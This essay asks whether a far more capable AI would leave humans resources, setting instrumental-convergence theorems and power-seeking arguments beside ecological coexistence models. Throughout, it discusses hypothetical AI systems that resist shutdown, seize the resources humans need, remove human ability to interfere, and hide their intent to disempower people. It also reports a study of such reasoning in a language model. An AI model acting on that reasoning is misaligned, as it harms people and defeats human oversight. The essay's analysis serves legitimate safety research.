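# When powerful goal-directed agents coexist with weaker ones rather than exclude them

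## Two predictions about strong and weak competitors

According to instrumental convergence, a thesis about artificial intelligence (AI), agents with very different goals would find many of the same means useful, above all survival and resources. Many people who accept it conclude that a sufficiently capable AI system would take every resource it could use, including those humans live on. Ecologists have studied contests between strong and weak competitors for about a century. They have found that the weaker one often survives, and they can state, at least roughly, when it does.

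The main case is an AI system far more capable than humanity. The AI is the stronger side, meaning the one better able to take and hold resources, and humans are the weaker side. To pursue its goal, the AI needs energy and matter, such as electricity, metals, and land for power plants and computers. Humans need energy and matter too, including food, water, breathable air and a tolerable climate. These needs partly overlap, since a field that grows wheat could hold solar panels instead. Would the AI leave humans enough to live on, and if so, why?

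### Goal-directed and indifferent agents

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) defines an intelligent system as one that has a goal and picks the actions most likely to achieve it. The definition fits neural networks, theorem provers and anything else that selects actions this way, and it doesn't require consciousness or feeling. A chess program is goal-directed within the game, but the worry is about systems that can also buy things, write software and build factories, and that choose among all these actions by how well each serves the goal. Saying that such a system "wants" energy means only that its choices tend towards getting energy.

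Economists describe an agent of this kind with a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how desirable the agent finds it. Omohundro expects advanced systems to come to fit this description, because agents that don't fit it waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis can drive in a circle forever, burning fuel without ending up better off by their own standards. A system able to rewrite its own software would have a reason to remove such loops, though how strong a reason is open to dispute. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, noted that an agent loses little by keeping some inconsistent beliefs if it expects nobody to exploit them. Real systems may well be only partly goal-directed, in which case predictions about perfectly goal-directed systems would fit them imperfectly.

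An agent is indifferent to others when its goals give no weight to what happens to them. One of Bostrom's examples is an AI whose only final goal, the only thing it pursues for its own sake, is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom argues that even a very intelligent system could have a goal this odd. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

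The sand-counting AI is indifferent to people rather than hostile. It gains nothing from human suffering as such, and would treat people well only as long as that helped the count. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also attributes the danger to indifference. It describes a hypothetical AI that cares about many strange things, perhaps millions, and happy, free humans are not the best way to get any of them.

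### The prediction from instrumental convergence

Counting sand and computing digits of pi are unrelated goals, but more computers would help with both. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) listed several such shared means and called them drives, meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom prefers to avoid the word because it suggests an inner urge. He observes that nobody has a drive to file a tax return, but people with very different aims file one because the trouble from not filing would interfere with nearly all of those aims.

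Survival is the simplest example. A chess robot can't win games once it is switched off, so a robot that chooses its actions to win more games has a reason to stay on, even though nobody programmed it to fear death. The same argument applies to resources. Omohundro lists space, time, free energy (energy available to do work) and matter. Having more of these helps with almost any goal, and nothing in a typical goal makes the agent care whom it hurts in getting them.

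It is tempting to reply that an AI with a modest goal would stop at a modest level. Bostrom thinks this is wrong, for two reasons:

- With mature technology an agent can turn raw matter and energy into nearly anything, including faster computers, backup copies and defences, so that it seldom runs out of uses for more.
- The price of getting more keeps falling. Once an agent can build one self-copying space probe, a single launch could start the settlement of a large part of the observable universe.

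Even an AI that cared only about its home planet could use distant resources to guard it and to calculate better ways to run it.

Bostrom writes that humans might be a threat and that "they certainly constitute physical resources". According to the online supplement, one threat is that people who have built one superintelligence can build another, which would be a serious rival for everything within reach. An AI that foresaw this would have a reason to act against humans early, even if it didn't want their resources.

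Bostrom states the thesis more carefully than the common summaries do. He holds that certain means raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. This gives an agent a reason to want those means, but whether it acts on that reason depends on what acting would take and what else it could do with the effort. He predicts unlimited expansion for what he calls a singleton, an agent with no significant rival or opposition. An agent whose technology makes gathering resources difficult may find that more are not worth the effort. Where an AI is unsure whether other powerful ones exist, Bostrom concedes that strategic considerations complicate the thesis in ways nobody yet fully understands, and may require important qualifications. Later theorems make parts of the thesis exact, but these caveats leave considerable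 room for cases in which the stronger side has a use for everything and still does not take it.

### The prediction from ecology

Ecology makes an equally bleak prediction for the weaker side. *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, by the biologist Garrett Hardin (1960), states that "complete competitors cannot coexist." Suppose that two species do not interbreed, live in the same territory and occupy the same niche, meaning that they use the same resources in the same way. If one multiplies even slightly faster than the other, it will eventually replace the other completely. Hardin added that no two rates in the real world are ever exactly equal, so one species always multiplies faster.

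He explained the mechanism with a hypothetical savings bank that pays one depositor 2 percent compound interest and the other 2.01 percent. Whenever their combined savings reach two million dollars, the bank confiscates one million, taking from each in proportion to their savings. The confiscations don't change the ratio between the two accounts, but the difference in interest shifts it slightly each year toward the second depositor, who eventually has practically all the money. The cap on total savings represents the limited food and shelter in any habitat.

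Hardin argued that the size of the gap between the interest rates does not affect who ends up with the money. A larger gap does make this happen much sooner. With equal starting balances and yearly compounding, the depositor on 2.01 percent needs about 47,000 years to reach 99 percent of the total. If the bank pays him 20 percent, he needs about 28 years.

The most often cited laboratory evidence is older. In *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), the Russian biologist Gause set out to combine experiments with the equations for competing populations that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra had worked out. He grew single-celled animals of the genus *Paramecium* in tubes of bacteria and yeast. Macmillan's textbook figure *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?* shows that each of three species reached a stable population when grown alone. *P. caudatum* died out when it shared a tube with *P. aurelia*,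 which also fed mainly on floating bacteria, but survived alongside *P. bursaria*, which fed mainly on yeast. Many ecologists named the principle after Gause, which Hardin thought curious, since Gause never stated it clearly and credited Lotka and Volterra.

Other experiments are harder to interpret. Thomas Park kept two species of flour beetle together in closed containers for more than a decade. By Hardin's account, one species always died out, but not always the same one, even when Park held conditions as constant as he could. A recent review, *Mechanisms promoting biodiversity in ecosystems* (Kang, Niu and Wang, 2024), instead cites Park for two beetle species that lived on the same flour for more than two years, and counts this as a violation of the principle. That conclusion seems premature, because two species could also coexist for two years while one was slowly excluding the other.

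Hardin would not have accepted any such case as a refutation. When two similar species persist together, he wrote, ecologists conclude that they have overlooked some difference between them and look for it. He knew that this was close to circular. He compared the principle to Newton's first law, which says that a body moves in a straight line unless a force acts on it. Nobody has ever seen a body free of all forces, but the law is useful because when a body does not move in a straight line, people look for the force responsible. Similarly, the exclusion principle requires ecologists to explain every instance of apparent coexistence.

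The standard example of species coexisting when one should exclude the others comes from Hutchinson's *The Paradox of the Plankton* (1961). Most phytoplankton, the microscopic algae that drift in lakes and seas, need the same things: light, carbon dioxide, nitrogen, phosphorus and a handful of other elements. Their turbulent water offers few separate places to specialize in, and nutrients run short in summer, so competition ought to be fierce. One species should win, yet dozens share the same water. Kang and colleagues estimate that the sunlit ocean holds more than 150,000 species of plankton, not counting bacteria and other cells without a nucleus.

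Hutchinson's main answer was that the competition never finishes. He compared the time one species needs to replace another with the time the environment needs to change significantly, as it does from season to season. If replacement is much faster, the stronger species excludes the weaker one. If the two times are similar, the advantage passes to another species before the current leader has won. If replacement is much slower, the species that copes best with the whole cycle of changes still excludes the others.

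This answer offers little comfort about AI because it depends on a fairly small gap between the competitors. A large gap, like the one the 20 percent account creates in Hardin's bank, ends the contest before conditions have time to change.

Two of Hutchinson's other suggestions do not depend on timing. An efficient alga may need a vitamin that a less efficient one releases into the water, in which case both persist. Alternatively, a predator may keep one competitor's numbers low, leaving room for the other. Hutchinson doubted that these effects could account for dozens of species, but one of them might be enough to explain the persistence of a single weaker competitor.

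Ecologists have since added more explanations, and some now question the premise. In *Phytoplankton community structuring in the absence of resource-based competitive exclusion* (2022), Behrenfeld, Bisson and colleagues argue that plankton cells are usually too far apart to compete directly for nutrients, so exclusion should be rare.

Ecology therefore predicts that a stronger competitor will eliminate a weaker one if the same resource limits both, conditions hold steady for long enough, and nothing else protects the weaker one. Kang and colleagues similarly restrict the modern version of this prediction to populations that have settled at constant levels. If any of these conditions fails, both species may persist, however unequal they are in other respects.

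Both predictions treat exclusion as the default outcome. Unlike the other prediction, the ecological one comes with many documented cases in which something prevented exclusion, and some mathematics for predicting when that will happen. But those cases involve algae and beetles, which can't foresee what will protect a rival and deliberately remove it.

### Four outcomes that the word "coexistence" can hide

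Debates about AI often set survival against extinction, as though these were the only possibilities. At least four are worth keeping apart:

1. Extinction. No humans remain.
2. Survival on a remnant. Some humans live on, with a small fraction of the land and energy they once had, perhaps because clearing them off it is not worth the trouble.
3. Survival without influence. Humans may be numerous and even comfortable, but the AI settles everything important and their choices do not alter its course.
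4. A real share. Humans hold resources and power of their own, enough that the AI has to take their decisions into account.

People living on a remnant would probably have no influence either. The third outcome is separate because humans could lose their influence while their material standard of living stayed the same or rose.

In ecology, coexistence covers all of these except extinction. *Chesson's coexistence theory* (Barabás, D'Andrea and Stump, 2018) describes in detail the usual test, which is whether each species can recover from low numbers while its competitors are at their normal numbers. Its eventual share does not matter, so a plant that covers one percent of a meadow coexists with the grass around it if it grows back after a bad year. By the same standard, humans could coexist with an AI indefinitely after losing all control over their future. But a species can fail the test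 while it is still alive, just as the poorer depositor in Hardin's bank is losing the whole time even though he still has money after ten thousand years.

The arguments for instrumental convergence also support some of the four outcomes more than others. According to the online supplement, an AI would prefer plans in which other agents make few or no relevant decisions, and would want to end humanity's ability to interfere with it. This is enough for the third outcome, without any premise about scarce land or energy. Extinction requires a further premise, either that the AI would gain more than it lost by taking what humans use, or that disarmed humans would still be dangerous enough to be worth killing.

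## Why an agent that maximizes would take every resource

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) gives a mathematical version of the premise that an AI would gain more than it lost by taking what humans use. It models an agent that spends and collects resources, and proves three theorems about when the agent takes them from a place whose fate doesn't matter to it. The proofs take a few lines each, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious will find the theorems trivial. But the model makes the argument's assumptions explicit, and where one of them fails, the stronger agent may have a reason to leave something for the weaker one.

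### Regions, resources and cheap lunches

The model divides the universe into n regions, each of which has a state, such as forest, bare rock or a field of solar panels. At each time step, the agent splits its resources among the regions and takes an action in each one. The resources it puts into a region determine which actions it can take there. An action can change the region's state, use up resources and produce new ones. Technology counts as a resource because having it makes further actions possible.

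The agent has a utility function for each region, and its total utility is the sum:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here sᵢ is the state of region i when the agent has finished acting. The agent picks a strategy with the highest total utility among those its resources allow. It is indifferent to a region if that region contributes the same utility whatever state it ends up in. If the agent is indifferent to h, the region where humans live, it acts there only to get resources for use elsewhere.

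Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" as a course of action in a region that returns everything the agent puts in and at some point yields something extra. Their example is solar panels, which take energy to make and later produce more than was used. The formal definition is stricter than the example because the agent must get its resources back at every step. Panels that need two years to produce the energy used to make them qualify only if a step lasts at least two years. A war in which the agent permanently lost equipment would not qualify at all.

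### The three theorems

- Theorem 1. Suppose the agent is indifferent to h, and h offers a cheap lunch that uses only resources the agent's best strategy doesn't need in other regions. Then at least one best strategy takes resources from h. Taking them costs nothing, so at worst it ties with leaving them.
- Theorem 2. Let u be the most utility the agent can get outside h while using nothing from h. Suppose the cheap lunch would supply what the agent needs for some plan b elsewhere, and U(b) > u. Then every best strategy takes resources from h.
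- Theorem 3. Now suppose the agent does care about h, by at most Δuₕ, which is the difference in utility between the best and the worst state h could be in. If U(b) > u + Δuₕ, every best strategy still takes resources from h.

Theorem 3 matters most for coexistence because it covers agents that care what happens to humans. Suppose an agent can reach a utility of 100 without touching the human region and 110 by using the region's resources. What happens to humans, from extinction to flourishing, can change its utility by at most 6. Using the resources gains the agent 10, which is more than 6, so no best strategy leaves the region alone. If human outcomes could change its utility by 15, the theorem would not apply, and the agent might or might not take anything. A fixed amount of concern therefore protects humans less as the agent finds better uses for the region's resources.

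In all three theorems, however, "taking resources" means only that the agent at some point gets something from the region that it didn't put in. An AI that set up one solar panel in the Sahara and took nothing else would satisfy the theorems. So would an AI that bought copper from humans, since it didn't put the copper there. To show that the agent would take everything, the argument has to work again for each remaining resource, and the agent has to gain more than it gives up every time.

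### A universe of six bits

Benson-Tilsen and Soares give an example in which the agent takes nearly everything. In their Bit Universe, each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, permanently turning it into an X, to gain one unit of energy. It can spend one unit to turn a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. Its utility is a weighted sum of the number of 1s in each region. If the human region has weight zero and the other regions contain at least as many 0s as the human region has bits, every best strategy burns all the bits in the human region or all but one.

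An example with two regions of three bits each shows why. The agent's home region starts as 000 and has weight 1. Suppose the human region starts as 101 and the people there need exactly that pattern. Without touching the human region, the agent can burn one of its own bits and use the energy to turn another into a 1, for a utility of 1. If it burns all three human bits instead, it can turn its whole home region into 1s, for a utility of 3.

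Giving the human region more weight changes the best strategy:

| Weight of the human region | Home region at the end | Human region at the end | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 111 | XXX | 3 |
| 0.25 | 111 | XXX | 3 |
| 0.6 | 11X | 1X1 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 1XX | 111 | 7 |

With a weight of 0.25, the agent cares about the human region but still burns it, because the bits are worth more to it as fuel. With a weight of 0.6, it burns the 0 and spares both 1s. Most of the region survives even though Theorem 3 applies (the agent's concern spans 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, and 3 > 1 + 1.8). With a weight of 2, the agent sacrifices its own bits to fill the human region with 1s.

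The people who needed 101 lose it in every row. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also conclude that an agent uses up a region it doesn't care about and rearranges one it does care about to suit its own values. They add that human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's, so the rearranged region is unlikely to suit humans.

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad objects that this addition goes well beyond what the theorems establish. He also points out that the weights come from outside the model, presumably from the designers, who could make the human weight large. Both objections seem right. But if a large weight is on the wrong thing, people get 111 when they needed 101. Whether they could live with that depends on how much the difference matters, which can't be determined from a model made of bits.

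### What the model takes for granted

Four assumptions do most of the work.

- Taking pays. Burning a bit costs nothing, and nobody guards the bits. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think that Earth is similar enough. They argue that richer supplies elsewhere, such as sunlight in space, would not protect humans, because the agent could take those and Earth's as well.
- Extra resources never hurt. In the model an unused resource lies idle at no cost. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, doubts that the same goes for options in general. A longer menu takes more thought to choose from, and having more options than others can provoke resentment and competition.
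- Nobody responds strategically. Other agents can exist in a region only if the main agent can already predict how its actions there will turn out. Nobody can bargain with it or build up a deterrent that changes what it can safely do.
- The agent really maximizes. It finds the best of all possible strategies, which no real system can do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect that a powerful system that only approximates this would strip a region too, if it could work out how. Their model does not cover an agent that stops at "good enough". Because utility is a sum over regions, it also excludes a goal that success in any one region would satisfy completely.

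In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the agent trades as long as trading yields more than force. This partly agrees with some earlier writers, who argued that cooperation is useful for nearly any goal, so intelligent machines would come to behave ethically. But Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect the agent to trade only while it is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. If it had a decisive advantage, meaning enough power to take everything while using few resources and with little risk of failure, it would get more by rearranging the human region, with little regard for whether anyone could still live there.

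### From useful to catastrophic

People often move from "resources would help this agent" to "this agent will take them all" as if it were a single step. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

- Goal Realization: certain things would raise the chance of achieving many different goals.
- Goal Pursuit: many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
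- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: many are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its power, with catastrophic results.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Gallow makes the same point in a way that relies less on ethics. Being a billionaire might help him too, but he is unlikely to try to become one because the wealth isn't worth the time it would take.

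These examples do not give humans the same kind of protection. Thorstad leaves the bank alone because he cares about others, which an indifferent agent by definition does not. Much of his case is that advanced AI is unlikely to be so indifferent, since language models already understand morality quite well. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, for sensible reasons. This is weak evidence about a much more capable agent, because a system can know what people consider wrong without acting on that knowledge. Thorstad himself notes that a system that wanted to disempower humans would gain nothing by admitting it.

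Gallow's reason for not chasing a billion dollars is the cost, and cost can restrain an indifferent agent as well.

### Counting goals

A later group of theorems starts from the number of goals that favour an action. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They represent a goal as a reward for each state the agent could be in, and measure the power of a state s by averaging over many possible goals:

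Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the total reward the agent collects from s onwards if it acts as well as possible. R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the agent can no longer influence. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state with no exit has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. If the agent can stay in a state or move permanently to one other state, the first state has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

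Suppose a patient agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with two spots, each of which it can occupy forever. There are six ways to assign three different rewards to these three outcomes, and four of them put the highest reward in the room. With 99 spots, 99 percent of the assignments would. Turner and colleagues prove a general version. If one action leads to a copy of everything another leads to, with only the names of the states changed, and the agent can't reach those states any other way, then at least as many reshufflings of the rewards favour the action with more options as favour the other. Since shutdown usually leaves only one option, most goals favour avoiding it. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's thesis, extends the theory from perfectly optimal behaviour to behaviour that systems learn in training.

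An agent could avoid shutdown in order to save the whales, so avoiding shutdown does not imply taking what humans need. Thorstad points out that Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

He also describes an alternative to the off switch, which he calls Dreamland. It is a huge network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep in different ways, and an agent that enters can never leave. Dreamland offers more options than the outside world, so by the same count most goals favour going in. Either this is an easy way to make AI safe, or counting options is a poor guide to what agents will do. The second seems more plausible, because an agent that wants paperclips gets none in Dreamland, however many states it has.

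Thorstad's last objection is to the reshuffling of values among outcomes. Someone who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her would prefer robbery if the two values were swapped. It doesn't follow that this person could easily have become a robber, because upbringing, like training, doesn't assign values to outcomes at random.

Dreamland and the reshuffling objection weaken the counting argument more than they weaken Benson-Tilsen and Soares's argument. The agent in their model has one particular utility function and takes resources because it can use them to get more of what it already values. Their theorems don't assume anything about what most goals are like, but they do assume that the agent can take resources without using up much of what it has.

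### How far random goals lean towards resources

Gallow grants, for the sake of argument, that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would want. He imagines one, named Sia, and draws its desires at random by assigning a value to each way the world could turn out, independently of the others. He finds that, for any two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either.

With more than two options, or a series of decisions, Sia leans towards choices that leave less to chance, choices that keep its desires as they are, and choices that allow more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards resources, technology or survival. The bias towards having more choices later can even work against survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If it plays and lives, it gets the same choice again. Roulette leads to more possible plans, so Sia will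 probably play, all else being equal.

The biases can also be small. In Gallow's example of three acts that leave different amounts to chance, Sia chooses them with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 percent. Gallow warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". Someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

It is unclear whether these biases threaten humans. A world without people might be more predictable, but the outcome of an attack would depend on how people responded, so attacking may leave more to chance than doing nothing. Some early actions make many later plans possible but also make the future less predictable. When a reader asked about such a case, Gallow replied that the biases favor opposite choices and that he has "no idea" which would be stronger.

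Gallow's results depend heavily on the assumption that Sia values each possible world independently. Most goals that anyone can describe assign related values to similar worlds. An agent that values a world with a million paperclips will probably value a world with a million and one, and more steel would help it in many situations. Drawing a separate random value for each world removes the regularity that makes resources useful. Gallow shows that the thesis does not follow from ignorance about goals alone, but the older argument is still strong for an agent that wants as much as possible of something physical.

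### What defenders reply, and where the size of the gap comes in

According to the online supplement *Instrumental Convergence*, the argument holds even if only one of an AI's preferences is open-ended, meaning that no amount of resources satisfies it completely. The AI can then use whatever its other preferences leave over. *Instrumental Convergence* acknowledges that a superintelligence could care deeply about humans, which would change the outcome, but argues that modest preferences about other things would not protect anyone.

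That is a good answer to the objection that most goals are limited, but not to the objection that acquiring resources has downsides. An open-ended preference gives the AI a use for more resources, but doesn't make them worth acquiring no matter the downsides. Some defenders tell Gallow that the downsides would be small for a superintelligence. He replies that a downside is whatever the agent doesn't want, so calling the downsides small already assumes something about its desires. His reply is only partly convincing. Nobody could rule out in advance that an agent would dislike any interruption to its work. But almost any agent with plans for the future would want to avoid wrecked machinery and the risk of destruction, and both shrink as its lead over other agents grows.

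In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defines an agent's power by the range of outcomes it could bring about, and with what probabilities. If one option allows everything that another allows and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first option. If that option widens the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

Most real choices involve trade-offs, though, and then it may be impossible to tell which option gives more power. Suppose an agent facing ten possible outcomes can either rule out one and leave the other nine equally likely, or make one three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that is happy with nine of the ten does better to rule out the bad one, because making a good one more likely still leaves a 1 in 12 chance of the bad one. An agent that likes only one of the ten does better to make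 that one more likely, which gives it a 1 in 4 chance of getting it instead of 1 in 9. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power could predict the choices of both agents.

This problem largely disappears near absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Absolute power serves nearly every goal at least as well as anything else does, so agents with very different goals would choose it, and many would accept large sacrifices or risks to get it. Tarsney makes exceptions for agents that already expect very good results without it and for cases where seeking it means sacrificing too much. If even the strongest agents can't hope for absolute power, and seeking more power is dangerous, he thinks the thesis may predict relatively little.

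One agent can gain power without another losing it. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each so deferential that any of them could decide the toppings, so all of them have absolute power over the pizza at once. Power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and will not defer to each other, as would probably be true of humans and an indifferent AI. Tarsney leaves open exactly when an agent that seeks power for itself would also have reason to take it from others.

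The thesis therefore predicts more about an AI that could take nearly everything than about one that still faces opposition. Even low odds of power-seeking would not be very reassuring, though. Tarsney writes that even a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power "would be more than enough to worry about".

### A test on a current model

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) looks for signs of instrumental convergence in OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small language model whose developers released copies from different points in its training. The model first learned to imitate example answers and then to favour the better of two answers. In the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it earned rewards for answers that a program can check, as in mathematics and coding. If rewarding success makes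 power-seeking more common, the increase should appear in this stage.

The researchers gave 16 copies of the model the same 76 tasks, which test for six kinds of reasoning, including reasoning about avoiding shutdown, breaking into computer systems and making copies of oneself. Another AI model judged whether each answer contained any of the six. It found such reasoning in 19 answers (25 percent) after the imitation stage, 29 (38 percent) after the preference stage and 35 (46 percent) early in the reward stage. The number then fell to 9 (12 percent) in the finished model. A larger version of the model started at 36 percent and ended at 22 percent.

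The height of the peak is uncertain. A second AI judge agreed with the first on only 55 percent of the answers at that point, not much better than chance for a yes-or-no question. The two agreed on 88 percent of the finished model's answers, although agreement is more likely when nearly every answer is harmless. The decline is evidence that rewarding correct answers does not steadily make a model like this one talk more about gaining power.

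It is much weaker evidence about whether an AI agent would take resources. The model only wrote text, so it had nothing to seize, and more land or electricity would have been no use to it because it was rewarded for correct proofs. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that such narrow training may not create the open-ended pressure that broader reinforcement learning could. A test closer to the theorems would give an agent a long task, make extra computing power easy to get, and measure how much more it took once it had enough to finish.

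## When competing species persist together

Nothing slows the agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model as it takes more resources. But an animal or plant population grows more slowly as it gets larger, because its members deplete their own food supply, crowd one another and pass on diseases. A strong competitor may therefore stop growing while enough is left for a weak one. Ecologists have worked out how early the strong species has to stop for the weak one to survive.

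### The invasion test

The usual starting point is Lotka and Volterra's equations for two competing species. With species 1 as the stronger side and species 2 as the weaker side, they are:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁(1 − a₁₁N₁ − a₁₂N₂)

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂(1 − a₂₂N₂ − a₂₁N₁)

N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of the two populations, and the left-hand sides are their rates of change. Each r is how fast a species grows when it has plenty of room. Each a measures how much one unit of a population slows growth. The first subscript is the species whose growth slows and the second is the species that slows it, so a₂₁ is the strong species' effect on the weak one, and a₁₁ is the strong species' effect on itself.

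A species on its own grows until the bracket reaches zero, which for the strong species happens at N₁ = 1/a₁₁. Suppose it has settled there and only a handful of the weak species remain, too few to slow anyone's growth. The weak species then grows, per individual, at the rate

r₂(1 − a₂₁/a₁₁)

This is its invasion growth rate. It is positive if a₂₁ is smaller than a₁₁, meaning that the strong species limits itself more than it limits the weak one. By the same reasoning, the strong species can recover from low numbers if a₁₂ is smaller than a₂₂. There are three possibilities:

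- Both species can recover. Neither can push the other out, and both persist.
- Only one can recover. It excludes the other.
- Neither can recover. Whichever is established first keeps the other out.

If neither species can recover, small early differences may determine which one survives. This is one possible explanation for the results of Park's flour beetle experiments, in which one species always died out, but not always the same one.

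The growth rates r₁ and r₂ don't affect whether a species can recover. If neither species can recover, the rates may affect which one wins from a given start. Otherwise they only affect how long the contest takes. If a₂₁/a₁₁ were 1.2, a weak species that could grow at 5 percent a year with plenty of room would instead shrink by about 1 percent a year, and would take some 70 years to lose half its numbers.

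The test is also valid regardless of how well the equations describe the populations, as *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* points out. An ecologist could in principle remove most of one species from a meadow and watch whether it grew back.

### A large advantage that does not exclude

Let both species limit themselves at a strength of 1, so that each would reach a population of 1 on its own. The weak species barely affects the strong one (a₁₂ = 0.1), but the strong species has a large effect on the weak one (a₂₁ = 0.8). Both populations stop changing when both brackets are zero:

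N₁ + 0.1N₂ = 1

0.8N₁ + N₂ = 1

The solution is N₁ ≈ 0.98 and N₂ ≈ 0.22. The strong species loses about 2 percent of the population it would have alone, and the weak one loses 78 percent but persists. If a₂₁ rises to 1.2, the weak species' invasion growth rate becomes −0.2r₂, so it dies out and the strong species returns to 1.

When a₂₁ is 0.8 and a₁₂ is 0.1, each unit of the strong species does eight times as much harm to the weak species as a unit of the weak species does to it. If a₁₂ falls to 0.001, the ratio rises to 800, but the weak species still settles at about 0.20. Its survival depends on how a₂₁ compares with a₁₁, not on its own effect on the strong species.

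The weaker side can therefore persist despite a large disadvantage, but a small change in how strongly the stronger side limits its own growth can exclude it. Suppose the strong species finds a way to live at twice the density, so that a₁₁ falls from 1 to 0.5. Each individual does no more harm than before, since a₂₁ is still 0.8, but there are twice as many. The weak species' invasion growth rate drops from 0.2r₂ to −0.6r₂, and it dies out. For humans, the corresponding question is whether anything would stop an AI's expansion before it took what they need. An AI that plans ahead might remove whatever was stopping it.

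### Niche overlap and fitness differences

The ecologist Peter Chesson rewrote the two conditions of the invasion test as a single inequality:

ρ < κ₁/κ₂ < 1/ρ

Here ρ is niche overlap, or how far the species limit each other compared with how far each limits itself. The fitness ratio κ₁/κ₂ measures the strong species' average advantage. (This "fitness" is not the fitness of evolutionary biology.) In terms of the coefficients:

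ρ = √(a₁₂a₂₁ / a₁₁a₂₂)

κ₁/κ₂ = √(a₂₁a₂₂ / a₁₂a₁₁)

Multiplying ρ by the fitness ratio κ₁/κ₂ gives a₂₁/a₁₁, so κ₁/κ₂ is less than 1/ρ exactly when a₂₁ is less than a₁₁, which is the condition for the weak species to recover. Dividing ρ by the fitness ratio gives a₁₂/a₂₂, so ρ is less than κ₁/κ₂ exactly when a₁₂ is less than a₂₂, which is the condition for the strong species to recover.

| Effect of strong on weak | Effect of weak on strong | Niche overlap ρ | Fitness ratio | Highest ratio that allows coexistence (1/ρ) | Outcome |
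|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.28 | 2.8 | 3.5 | Both persist |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.028 | 28 | 35 | Both persist |
| 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 3.5 | 2.9 | Weak species dies out |

Hardin's savings bank corresponds to complete overlap, ρ = 1, because each dollar that either depositor saves brings the next confiscation closer for both. Coexistence then requires a fitness ratio of exactly 1, and the second depositor's ratio, 2.01/2 = 1.005, is too high.

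Field and laboratory measurements show the same dependence on overlap. Barabás and colleagues describe work by Chu and Adler, who used 13 to 40 years of maps of individual plants in five grasslands in western North America. The fitness ratio averaged 1.5, but overlap averaged only 0.29, which would allow coexistence at ratios up to about 3.4. Narwani and colleagues grew phytoplankton together in the laboratory. With one exception, the fitness ratios were below 1.3, so the competitors were more nearly equal than the grassland plants. But overlap ranged from 0.65 to 1.1, and only about half of the competitors should have been able to coexist.

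### Stabilizing and equalizing mechanisms

Chesson's inequality suggests two ways a weaker competitor can persist. A stabilizing mechanism, such as fungi that each attack only one plant species, lowers niche overlap. When a plant becomes rare, its fungi decline too and it can recover, while the common plant suffers from its own fungi. An equalizing mechanism, such as a disease that hurts the stronger species more no matter how common that species is, brings the fitness ratio closer to 1. If niche overlap is complete, an equalizing mechanism can only slow exclusion, unless it makes the two species exactly equal in fitness.

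Both kinds can be tried on the weak species that died out in the example, with a₂₁ at 1.2 and a₁₂ at 0.1:

- Stabilizing: lower both effects by a quarter, to 0.9 and 0.075. The fitness ratio stays at 3.5, but the limit rises from 2.9 to 3.8, and the weak species persists.
- Equalizing: lower a₂₁ to 0.9 and raise a₁₂ to 0.133. The limit stays at 2.9, but the fitness ratio falls to 2.6, and the weak species persists.

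Each time, though, the weak species survives because a₂₁ is now 0.9, which is below a₁₁. The new terms describe the same change in two ways but don't explain its cause.

Barabás and colleagues, who are critical of the theory, consider stabilization and competitive advantage to be summary statistics, useful in roughly the way gross domestic product is. They argue that "enough stabilization is the key to coexistence" means only that every species has a positive invasion growth rate. They add that a species' competitive advantage changes with the conditions and with the other competitors present. Ecologists also use the terms in two different senses, one for pairs of species and one for larger communities. Song, Barabás and Saavedra (2019), in *On the Consequences of the Interdependence of Stabilizing and Equalizing Mechanisms*, prove that no choice of parameters makes the two senses agree.

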